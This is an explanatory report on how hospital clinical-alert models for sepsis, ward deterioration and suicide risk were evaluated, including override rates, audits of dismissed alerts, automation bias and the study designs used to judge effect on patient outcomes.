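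Dutta and colleagues doubt the 44% figure. Cull and colleagues used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, and a hospital that launches a sepsis campaign will probably look harder and find milder cases. Suppose that a hospital records 100 sepsis cases in a year and 15 of the patients die. The next year, 100 similar patients arrive and 15 die, but staff also record 50 mild cases they would once have labeled as simple infections, and one of those patients dies. The death rate has dropped from 15% to under 11%, even though patients did no better than before. Tarabichi adds that recorded sepsis mortality has been falling for years, and that staff often perform better when they know someone is watching. MetroHealth chose to randomize partly for these reasons.

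The model has not sped up treatment at every hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the model than without it. They suggest that version 1 was unlikely to speed up the decision to give antibiotics because it used that decision as an input.

The large 2026 validations of version 2 did not measure whether its alerts prevent deaths, and Wong and colleagues call for a study of its effect on mortality. A hospital about to replace version 1 could contribute to such a study by initially using ID numbers to decide which patients' alerts staff will see, as MetroHealth did. The study would need many more patients than MetroHealth's 598 to determine whether the alerts prevent deaths, so it would probably require several health systems to cooperate.

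## Clinician responses to sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins

Clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals around Baltimore and Washington responded to most alerts from a different sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of those alerts. Studies of most other alert systems report response rates of 6% to 45%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

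### From the alert to the doctor's answer

Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning laboratory at Johns Hopkins, began work on TREWS with colleagues in 2015 and later founded a company, Bayesian Health, that sells a version of it. Her team trained the model on five years of records from three hospitals. It combines a patient's history with current vital signs and test results into a risk score for sepsis. It also accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis in the data, such as chronic kidney disease, which may cause alarming kidney test results without an infection.

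The software sent an alert only when a patient had a high score and the record also showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The developers added the second condition after feedback from clinicians, so that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to confirm. Henry and colleagues argue that doctors tend to reject predictions they cannot yet verify. Hopkins therefore achieved its high response rate partly by warning doctors later.

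In Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, an emergency physician explains that the alert is a note in the corner of the patient's record, and that the clinician can keep working without answering it. The note leads to a page listing the measurements that went into the score, with a star beside the most important. To choose the stars, the software replaces each measurement in turn with the population average and recalculates the risk. If the risk changes most when an average lactate result replaces the patient's own, lactate gets a star.

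On the same page, the doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. A separate section holds the treatment orders. Clinicians answered 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 34% of all alerts. The model's sensitivity was 82%.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital to learn why clinicians used TREWS. All preferred it to the hospital's previous alert, a fixed rule based on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. One doctor complained that the old alert called for another lactate test whenever anyone opened the chart, even after a clinician had ruled out sepsis. Few understood how TREWS differed from the old alert, and some wrongly believed it also checked measurements against fixed limits.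 The clinicians trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on different patients, because colleagues recommended it, and because they could question the developers and ask for changes.

Another hospital that buys the software may not get the same response. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that so much contact with developers is unusual. They also interviewed only volunteers, who may have liked the system more than their colleagues did.

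### What the 2022 evaluations compared

Also in 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of how TREWS patients fared. Physician's Weekly reports that the system monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals, and that the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. According to TechNewsLit, the data run from April 2018 to September 2020, and clinicians confirmed some 4,200 of the alerts within three hours, which leaves nearly 2,700 not confirmed in that time.

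After statistical adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours than among the others. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies adjusted death rates of roughly 18% and 14%. Patients with prompt confirmations also had less organ failure and shorter stays. In a companion study led by Katharine Henry, such patients got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner, according to the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

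TREWS was running for both groups. The comparison group consisted of patients whose doctors had dismissed the alert, confirmed it late or never addressed it. Every patient in the analysis had sepsis, so the dismissed alerts included missed diagnoses. Patients whose doctors recognize sepsis early would be expected to do better than patients whose doctors overlook it, with or without an alert. These results therefore do not show that TREWS cut deaths by almost a fifth, despite headlines to that effect.

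The two groups may also have differed from the start. Suppose that alerts have no effect, and that 1,000 patients have textbook sepsis, of whom 10% die. Another 1,000 have sepsis that is hard to tell apart from their cancer or heart failure, and 25% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the textbook cases but only 40% of the confusing ones. Of the 1,200 patients with a prompt confirmation, 180 die, or 15%. Of the other 800, 170 die, or 21%. The alerts did not cause this six-point gap, yet it is wider than the one Adams and colleagues found.

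Staffing could have a similar effect. A ward with enough nurses and doctors will answer alerts faster and probably do everything else faster too. Doctors also hurry to the patients who look sickest, and those patients are more likely to die. This may bias the study in the opposite direction, making it understate the benefit.

Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only as far as the records contain them. The clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed said they also relied on what they could see at the bedside, and one emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Researchers working from the same records can't adjust for bedside observations that were never recorded.

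Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, note that the study had no group without TREWS and cite concerns about which cases the analysis left out. It excluded patients who were already on antibiotics when the alert came. That makes sense in a study of how quickly doctors respond, but it means the 18.7% applies to only some sepsis patients. The wider TREWS data included more than 17,500 encounters with sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot estimate the lives it would save by taking 18.7% of all its sepsis deaths. The analysis also left out false detections, so it could not count any harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

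The studies support the view that early recognition and treatment help, but they don't show how much of either the software caused. MetroHealth's trial of Epic's model had fewer than a tenth as many patients, but it is better evidence about cause because it was randomized. The developers of TREWS also helped evaluate it. In Scientific American, Mark Sendak, a physician at Duke who works on a similar program, praised the TREWS studies but hoped for standardized trials guided by partners with no stake in the results.

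### The commercial version and its clearance

Later results for Bayesian Health's product cover its accuracy but not patients' survival. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that thirteen of its hospitals were using the software and that it planned to extend it to its other hospitals in Ohio and Florida. In a pilot covering more than 3,330 patients at its Fairview Hospital, the software raised a tenth as many false alerts as older rule-based tools, identified 46% more sepsis cases, and alerted staff before the first antibiotics in seven times as many cases. The older tools are easy to beat. The announcement also gives no case counts, so "seven times" could mean a rise from 3 cases to 21 or from 100 to 700. Cleveland Clinic has invested in the company.

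The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the product 510(k) clearance on April 30, 2026. This clearance requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that patients live longer. Bayesian Health compared its device with the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which hospitals use once for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's software monitors all adult patients throughout their stay.

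The FDA's clearance summary (2026) describes a test of the device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software screened out the encounters with no signs of infection and organ dysfunction, and physicians reviewed the rest and found 233 cases of sepsis. The device flagged 185 of these (79.4%) and missed 48. The study's criterion required the lower end of the confidence interval for this rate to exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device anyway on the "totality" of its performance.

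The device left 89.5% of the encounters without sepsis unflagged but falsely flagged the other 784 at least once. The PPV per encounter was therefore 185 ÷ 969, or about 19%. Of the 1,895 individual flags, 221 were correct, a PPV of 11.7%, so staff would have to check eight or nine flags for each correct one. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so these figures do not show how much warning doctors would get.

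A Bayesian Health executive quoted in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* said that "missing a single case is catastrophic". The device missed one in five cases, so hospitals will still have to check for sepsis in patients it doesn't flag.

The device's 115 inputs include medications and requests for specialist consultations. Such orders led to label leakage in version 1 of Epic's model. A hospital considering the device should ask how accurate it is when researchers exclude every score after the first such order.

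The clearance came with a plan for Bayesian Health to monitor accuracy after sale, investigate any decline and inform users. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), it did not include a predetermined change control plan, which would have let the company make specified changes to the model without a new submission.

### What an override rate can show

A hospital can easily calculate its override rate, because the software logs every response. The rate depends on how many alerts are true and on how well clinicians can tell which ones are:

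Override rate = PPV × overrides of true alerts + (1 − PPV) × overrides of false alerts

Suppose the PPV is 0.2, close to the per-encounter figure in the FDA test. If clinicians override 10% of the true alerts and 90% of the false ones, the override rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 74%. These clinicians are exercising good judgment, but they have the same override rate as clinicians who dismiss 74% of all alerts at random, without looking at the patient.

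| Per 1,000 alerts | Clinicians who judge well | Clinicians who dismiss at random |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts overridden | 20 | 148 |
| False alerts overridden | 720 | 592 |
| Override rate | 74% | 74% |
| True alerts followed | 180 | 52 |
| False alerts followed | 80 | 208 |
| Share of overridden alerts that were true | 2.7% | 20% |
| Share of followed alerts that were true | 69% | 20% |

The clinicians who dismiss at random dismiss 128 more alerts for patients with sepsis per 1,000 alerts, but the override rate would not reflect this difference.

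A change in the override rate can also have more than one cause. Suppose the rate rises from 74% to 82%. The model may have become less accurate, with its PPV falling from 0.2 to 0.1, while clinicians still override 10% of true alerts and 90% of false ones (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Or the model may be unchanged while tired staff now override half of the true alerts (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82). In the first case the hospital should repair or replace the model, and in the second it should find out why staff have stopped responding to patients who need them. A sudden rise is still useful to know about because either cause requires action.

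### Checking overridden alerts against outcomes

To tell whether clinicians are judging alerts well or dismissing them at random, an overseer has to take a random sample of overridden alerts and find out which of those patients had sepsis. In a sample of 100, about 3 patients would have had sepsis if the clinicians judged well and about 20 if they dismissed alerts at random, so even a small audit would show the difference.

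A second sample, of alerts that clinicians followed, makes it possible to calculate the other quantities in the formula. In the first column of the table, clinicians overrode 74% of alerts, and 2.7% of those were true, so 2% of all alerts were both true and overridden. Clinicians followed the other 26%, and 69% of those were true, so 18% of all alerts were both true and followed. Adding the 2% and the 18% gives a PPV of 20%, which means clinicians overrode 2 of every 20 true alerts, or 10%.

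The audit should separate dismissed alerts from unanswered ones because they need different remedies. A dismissal can be a mistaken judgment about the patient, while an unanswered alert may have reached someone who was off shift. The two can be separated in TREWS because doctors enter dismissals in the system, while 11% of its alerts had no evaluation.

Reviewers also need to know when treatment began. If a patient with sepsis was already on the right antibiotics, dismissing the alert did not delay treatment. The overrides that matter most are those in which a patient had untreated sepsis and treatment did not begin for hours. When reviewing alerts that doctors followed, reviewers should allow for the fact that a true alert can look false because treatment worked.

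A hospital could reduce the cost of an audit by using a computer to screen out clearly negative encounters, as the FDA test did, so that physicians do not have to read every chart. Physicians in that test reviewed a portion of the removed encounters to check the screening. They did not know what the computer had concluded. Reviewers in a hospital audit should also not know whether a colleague overrode the alert, because they might then judge the case more kindly or more harshly than the chart warrants.

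### When clinicians follow a wrong prediction

A low override rate can hide overreliance on alerts, since clinicians who followed every alert, true or false, would have an override rate of zero. One clinician at the community hospital told Henry and colleagues that many people "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

The most striking experiment on this comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly:

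| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The same people read both kinds of mammogram, so differences in skill between readers cannot explain the drop. But the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping the readers, and wrong ones do less harm than the table might suggest. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports an experiment in which wrong feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The size of the effect depends on the setting, but in both experiments the less experienced people were more easily misled. A hospital that audits sepsis alerts could reasonably take a larger sample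 from shifts staffed mainly by junior doctors.

A doctor on a ward can examine the patient and order more tests, which a radiologist looking at a single image cannot do, so ward doctors may defer less to sepsis alerts. The Hopkins figures don't show whether they do. Papareddy and colleagues put the PPV of TREWS at about 27%, yet clinicians confirmed about 34 of every 100 alerts. If both figures apply to the same alerts, clinicians confirmed at least 7 of every 100 alerts for patients who did not have sepsis by the researchers' definition. They may have deferred to the software or used a broader definition of sepsis.

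*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends measuring deference directly by recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting how often a correct first decision became a wrong one. This method suits image reading better than sepsis, because a sepsis alert often arrives before the doctor has formed an opinion. A hospital can instead show alerts for a random half of patients, as MetroHealth did, and compare how many people without sepsis receive antibiotics in each half.

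Clinicians can also trust the absence of an alert too much. If a doctor assumes that an unflagged patient is safe, the log shows no override because there was no alert to override. An overseer can find these cases only by identifying patients who turned out to have sepsis but were never flagged, then checking whether they waited longer for antibiotics than similar patients did before the hospital started using the model.

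## Nurses who screen deterioration alerts at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, which both insures patients and runs hospitals, uses a system called the Advance Alert Monitor at all 21 of its hospitals in Northern California. The system sends alerts about deteriorating patients to off-site nurses, who read the chart before they call the ward, whereas sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins went straight to clinicians on the ward. In a large evaluation published in 2020, high-risk patients were about a sixth less likely to die once their hospital had the program. Researchers still do not know how much of that difference came from the model and how much from the nurses.

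### A threshold chosen for its workload

The model estimates the chance that a patient on a general ward will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes it as a logistic regression that Kaiser fitted to 649,418 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013. About 3% of those stays included a deterioration. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, earlier diagnoses and how long the patient has been in the hospital. The software calculates a new score every hour for all ward patients except those who have chosen comfort care only.

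The system raises an alert when a patient's estimated risk reaches 8%. Clinicians at the first two hospitals agreed to that threshold before the launch because they could accept the resulting workload of about 10 to 12 alerts for each true case, according to *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016). If the model is well calibrated, every flagged patient has at least an 8% chance of deteriorating, so staff should have to review no more than 12.5 alerts per true case on average. If the true risk for patients with a predicted risk of 8% fell to 4%, staff could have to review up to 25.

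*Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* reports a workload of one alert a day for every 35 patients. At that rate, the model caught 49% of deteriorations. Another computer model, eCART, caught 44%, and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can add up by hand, caught 40%. Dummett and colleagues give a sensitivity of about 25% for the same 8% threshold. The two figures probably measure different things. The lower one may include only alerts that came within 12 hours of the event, since about half of the alerts did, and half of 49% is close to 25%. By either figure, the model misses at least half of the deteriorations, and Kaiser kept all the usual ways for ward staff to call for help.

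### From the ward's screen to a remote nurse

The pilot began in South San Francisco in November 2013 and in Sacramento the following April. Scores appeared on the ward's computer dashboard every six hours, and a nurse from the rapid-response team, which goes to patients who suddenly get worse, had to check the dashboard for them. Managers feared that a hospital could face a malpractice claim if staff ignored a score in the record, so they insisted on an agreed response to every alert.

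*Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals* (Escobar, Turk and colleagues, 2016) reports that one hospital averaged two alerts a day and the other four. The software also broke down at times. It once stopped issuing alerts over a weekend, and another time one class of patients stopped receiving scores. With so few alerts, a ward could easily mistake a breakdown for a quiet day. An overseer should therefore track the number of patients scored as well as the number of alerts.

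When Kaiser extended the program to its other hospitals, it took the scores off the ward dashboards and had remote nurses screen the model's alerts before they reached the rapid-response team. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports about 16,000 alerts a year, roughly two a day per hospital. The remote nurses have critical care experience and at least a master's degree, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017 new knowledge innovations and improvements* (2018).

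When an alert arrives, the remote nurse reads the chart and, if it supports the alert, phones the rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and consults the physician, who can change the treatment, move the patient to intensive care or call in palliative care specialists. The rapid-response nurse has three hours to act and document what was done, and the remote nurse checks the chart afterward. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports compliance consistently above 90%.

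In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts, 10 are for patients who will deteriorate. The remote nurse passes on 9 of these and 36 of the 90 false alerts. The ward then gets 45 calls instead of 100, and the share that are correct rises from one in ten to one in five. Silencing repeated alerts can't raise the share this way, but a nurse might by finding, for example, a note in the chart that explains an odd test result.

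But the remote nurse in the example also stopped one true alert, and the ward staff will not know about it. Neither Escobar nor AHRQ reports how many alerts Kaiser's nurses stop or how those patients fare. An overseer would want both figures and could get them by auditing a sample of stopped alerts, as with overridden ones.

### The 2020 evaluation

Kaiser introduced the program at the 19 remaining hospitals in stages from August 2016 to January 2019. The three hospitals where managers expected the most deaths and other bad outcomes went first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on geography and the availability of training teams. The staggered rollout therefore resembled a stepped-wedge trial, except that the order was mostly not random.

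Escobar and his team used stored records to calculate scores for patients at every hospital, including those that did not have the program yet. If a patient's risk reached 8% at a hospital without the program, they recorded an alert that no one had seen and placed the patient in the comparison group. At hospitals with the program, a patient who triggered an alert counted toward its results even if staff ignored the alert. This comparison is fairer than the one in the Hopkins study, which grouped patients by how quickly their doctors had responded.

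The study covered 548,838 hospital stays, and patients reached the threshold in 43,949 of them.

| | Program running | Program not yet running | After adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 | |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | Risk 16% lower (10% to 22%) |
| Entered intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | Risk 9% lower (2% to 16%) |
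| Average stay of survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days | Discharge rate 7% higher (3% to 11%) |

Escobar estimated that the program prevented 520 deaths a year, with a confidence interval of 209 to 831.

The analysis compared each hospital with itself, so lasting differences between hospitals cannot explain the result. It also adjusted for the general trend in deaths over those years, but it could not adjust for anything else that changed at a hospital when the program began. Each launch included training, new rules for the response team and better access to palliative care, and Escobar accepts that a broad change in hospital culture could have produced the benefit. The researchers looked for changes in care that might explain the lower death rate, but found no clinically significant ones in how often staff took vital signs or in the treatments they gave.

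Unadjusted mortality after an alert was lower with the program at all 19 hospitals, which would be surprising if the program did nothing and deaths were not already falling. But some of the largest drops came at hospitals that had only just started. At one that joined in November 2018, the rate fell from 15% to 6% over the next three and a half months. Few people would expect any alert to prevent more than half of deaths, so chance or some other change probably contributed. These late starters don't determine the overall result, since the first five hospitals supplied two thirds of the stays with the program running. The researchers also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may have slightly favored the program because every hospital had it by the end of the study.

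Patients who never reached the threshold generated no alerts, but their risk of entering intensive care was still 6% lower with the program running, compared with 9% lower for patients with alerts. Part of the fall in intensive care use may therefore have had little to do with the alerts. The risk of dying was 16% lower among patients who reached the threshold and only 3% lower among those who did not, and the 3% difference could be chance. That pattern supports a real effect on patients with alerts. It also gives some reassurance that the program did not harm other patients by drawing staff away from them.

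Once every hospital had the program, Kaiser had no comparison group left. AHRQ's 2023 account repeats the 2020 results and adds no newer figures on deaths. Kaiser ranks its hospitals each year on how well they follow the alert procedure, and has praised intensive care nurses in Antioch for coming first six years in a row. But the ranking does not show whether patients still benefit.

### Patients just above and just below the threshold

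A hospital that already sends alerts about every high-risk patient can estimate the alerts' effect without switching them off. Stanford Hospital in California sends an alert when a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index reaches 65 out of 100. A patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.2, and a slightly different pulse reading could have reversed their scores, but only the second patient's team gets an alert. If patients just above 65 do clearly better than patients just below it, the alert is the likely reason.

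Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. They plot the rate of bad outcomes against the score and fit one line to patients below the threshold and another to those above it, giving the most weight to patients closest to the threshold. Suppose that at the threshold score of 65, the line for patients below it is at 35% and the line for patients above it is at 25%. The alert then reduced bad outcomes by an estimated ten percentage points for patients at the threshold.

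*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to four Stanford units. Each alert went to the patient's nurse and physician together and prompted them to meet and work through a checklist, but did not require any particular treatment. Of 9,938 patients admitted between January 2021 and November 2022, 963 had a peak score within seven points of the threshold. The alert reduced the chance of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

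The researchers then repeated the analysis where the software had calculated scores but staff had not seen them, and found no significant gap at 65. This is a strong check, because a false gap created by the scoring method should have appeared there too. Patients on either side of the threshold were also similar in age and in their other illnesses. The result depends somewhat on how many patients the analysis includes. When the researchers widened the range beyond nine points on either side, the confidence interval began to include zero.

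The outcome is also an imperfect measure of patients' health, because staff decide when to call a rapid-response team or transfer a patient to intensive care. A nurse who has just met the physician about a patient may see no need to call the team, so some of the reduction could reflect a different way of getting help rather than healthier patients. The estimate for deaths in the hospital was 0.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. Escobar's estimate for Kaiser, a reduction of 3.8 points in deaths within 30 days, is well inside that range, so the Stanford result is compatible with it.

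An overseer can use this method with few additional resources, because the hospital already stores the scores and outcomes, and the analysis doesn't require a control hospital or withholding alerts. But the method is valid only if nothing else relevant changes at the threshold and staff don't treat patients who score 64 like those who score 65, which they might if they could see the scores. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold. Patients with much higher scores may be so obviously ill that the alert adds nothing.

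Kaiser is well suited to this method because it hides the scores from ward staff and has far more patients than Stanford. Narrowing Stanford's interval for deaths from about six points either way to two would require about nine times as many patients. Roughly 12,500 stays a year reach the threshold at Kaiser, against 771 in 22 months at Stanford, so Kaiser could probably get a useful answer within a year or two.

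### Alerts that go straight to the ward

Screening by nurses may not be essential. CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, does not use a screening nurse. It runs hourly and sends alerts directly to the phones of ward physicians and the nurse in charge, according to *From compute to care*. Unanticipated deaths fell by 26% after the hospital introduced it, according to Miller (2024), writing for the University of Toronto.

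The evaluation, by Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), was not randomized. It compared general medicine admissions before and after the launch (13,649 in total) and used 8,470 admissions to specialist units without alerts to account for other changes over time, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The alerts ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, when the pandemic was changing both who came to the hospital and how staff worked, and those changes may have affected general medicine wards and specialist units differently. The study also left out palliative patients, according to The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast. If alerts lead to earlier talks about palliative care, fewer deaths will count as unanticipated even if no one lives longer. This problem affects Kaiser's 30-day figure less because that figure includes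 deaths after a move to palliative care.

Stronger evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use an early warning system or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. The software looks for signs of worry in how nurses keep records and shows a risk level to the whole care team. Like version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, it picks up what staff already suspect, but it relies on nurses' suspicions and can alert doctors who do not share them.

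Other direct alerts have achieved less. Escobar cites a randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care. In a study by Bedoya and colleagues, an automated version of NEWS changed neither outcome, and ward nurses largely ignored it. Screening may help where staff would otherwise ignore alerts, though it is not the only way to make alerts work.

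### Whether the nurses or the model made the difference

Kaiser Permanente credits both the software and the way its staff work together, which is plausible. Two groups of nurses have different jobs. The remote nurses filter alerts and check that someone has acted. The rapid-response nurses go to the patient, and at hospitals with the program they have no regular patients of their own. AHRQ reports that Kaiser needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses per hospital, which is exactly enough to keep one on duty around the clock if a full-time week is 40 hours.

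Across the 19 hospitals, this comes to about 80 full-time posts. If the program prevents 520 deaths a year, that is six or seven per post, or two or three at the low end of the confidence interval. The remote nurses are an extra cost, which Kaiser can spread over 21 hospitals but a single hospital would bear alone. On the other hand, rapid-response nurses also do other work, including answering cardiac arrests, so the alerts take up only part of their time.

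The pilot gives reason to doubt that remote screening produced most of the benefit. Its two hospitals had no remote nurses, yet Kaiser's early published results, apparently from the pilot, showed 32% lower odds of death within 30 days. The pilot was small and not randomized, so that figure is probably too high.

The benefit also may not have depended on this particular model. At the same number of alerts, NEWS would have caught 40 deteriorations for every 49 the model caught. If the benefit is proportional to the number of cases caught, the same nurses using NEWS, which is calculated by hand, would have achieved about four fifths of it. Stanford used the Epic index, which was worse than NEWS at identifying deteriorating patients in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison covering 362,926 patient encounters. At its high-risk threshold, the Epic index gave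 a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS. Stanford still saw fewer emergencies after its alerts, perhaps because they brought a nurse and a physician together to discuss the patient.

Comparing patients just below and just above Kaiser's 8% alert threshold would answer part of the question. Both groups are in the same hospitals, with the same staff training and the same response team on duty. If their death rates were equal, the benefit found in 2020 probably came from the extra staff or a change in culture, and the alerts added little for patients near the threshold. If patients just above 8% did better, the alerts and the care that followed them helped. But the alert and the remote nurse's involvement both begin at 8%, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

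Separating the nurses' effect from the model's requires random assignment. Kaiser could send a random half of its alerts through the remote nurses and the other half directly to the rapid-response nurse, then compare deaths between the two groups of patients, including those whose alerts a remote nurse stopped. To measure what the model adds, it could keep the nurses and randomly assign some hospitals to use NEWS instead of the model, with the threshold set to produce the same number of alerts.

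## Interruptive suicide-risk alerts at Vanderbilt

Kaiser Permanente employed nurses to make sure someone followed up its alerts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville tested a cheaper measure, changing how an alert appears on the screen. In a randomized trial at its neurology clinics, clinicians chose to assess a patient's suicide risk after 42% of alerts that interrupted their work, compared with 4% of alerts that appeared only as a notice in the chart. But the trial lasted six months and produced about four interruptive alerts per clinician, too few to show whether clinicians would keep responding.

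### The model and its silent run

The Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood model (VSAIL) estimates the chance that a patient will attempt suicide in the next 30 days. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of past patients. The inputs are age, sex, race, diagnoses, medications, the number of hospital, emergency and day-surgery visits in the past five years, and a measure of poverty in the patient's zip code. None of these inputs comes from a questionnaire, so the model can score patients in clinics that do not routinely ask about suicide. The software calculates the score when the patient checks in.

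The developers trained the model on 3,250 confirmed cases of attempted suicide and 12,695 adults with no history of an attempt. Attempts are far rarer among ordinary patients than in this sample, so they expected the model's probabilities to be wrong in practice. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues ran the model silently on 77,973 patients from June 2019 to April 2020 (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, 2021). They used outcomes from the first five months to correct the probabilities, and calibration improved over the next five.

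The AUROC for suicide attempts was 0.80 overall. It was 0.84 in the adult hospital and 0.70 in the emergency department, but only 0.54 in psychiatric care, barely better than guessing. In settings that did not screen every patient for suicide risk, about 10% of scores were 2% or higher. At that threshold, the model identified 29 of the 58 recorded attempts, a sensitivity of 50%, and staff would have to evaluate 225 patients to find one who went on to attempt suicide. If each screening takes a minute, as Walsh and colleagues assume, finding that one patient would take nearly four hours, plus the time for longer conversations with patients who report suicidal thoughts.

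### The trial in three neurology clinics

Vanderbilt chose neurology because not all of its neurology clinics screened for suicide risk, although some of their patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, are at increased risk. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that ran from August 2022 to February 2023 in clinics for movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioral and cognitive neurology. In that time 6,062 patients made 7,732 visits. The model estimated a risk of at least 2% at 596 visits (8%), involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians. The researchers did not ask patients for consent, partly because the request could have prompted a conversation about suicide.

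The software randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two kinds of alert. At 289 visits, a window popped up on the clinician's screen. At the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician hovered over them. Both versions offered the same choices, so the trial isolated the effect of the interruption.

| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
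|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The 42% figure is based on what clinicians selected in the alert window. VUMC (2025) announced it as the share of alerts that led doctors to conduct an assessment, but reviewers found a documented assessment in only 63 of those 121 cases. In the other 58, some clinicians may have talked to the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked to get rid of the window. An overseer who counts clicks instead of documented assessments could therefore report nearly twice as many.

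A year earlier, before the alerts existed, clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The pop-up nearly tripled that rate, while the rate with the passive notice was half as high. This comparison across years is weaker evidence than the randomized one, but it gives no sign that the notice helped. The notice might even have done harm, because the same clinicians received both kinds of alert and may have begun to assume that a patient without a pop-up was safe.

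Vanderbilt's clinicians also helped design the alerts, and the team briefed their departments and sent out a training video. A hospital that introduces a similar pop-up without this preparation may get a weaker response from clinicians.

### What the trial could not measure

The trial could not show whether either alert prevents suicide attempts. The researchers found no record of an attempt, suicidal thoughts or a psychiatric admission in the 30 days after any of the 596 visits. The trial also had no randomized group without alerts. If one in 225 flagged visits precedes an attempt, a trial would need about 21,000 flagged visits to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of attempts. These three clinics would take about 18 years to reach that number.

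The lack of recorded events also suggests that the model's predicted risks were probably much too high in neurology. The average predicted risk among flagged patients was about 3.4%, which implies around 19 attempts among 561 people. Prevention cannot explain the difference, since about half of those attempts should have occurred in the passive-notice group, where clinicians rarely chose to assess anyone.

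The model could still have ranked patients correctly. At the silent run's rate of one in 225, the trial would have had only two or three attempts, so the absence of any could be chance. But in the silent run, one in 23 of the highest-risk predictions preceded a recorded episode of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, the trial should have had about 26 such episodes. Neurologists may record suicidal thoughts less often than emergency doctors, and Vanderbilt's records may not include care elsewhere. Or the model may work less well in these clinics, since the silent run covered hospital, emergency and day-surgery visits.

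### How responses change as alerts accumulate

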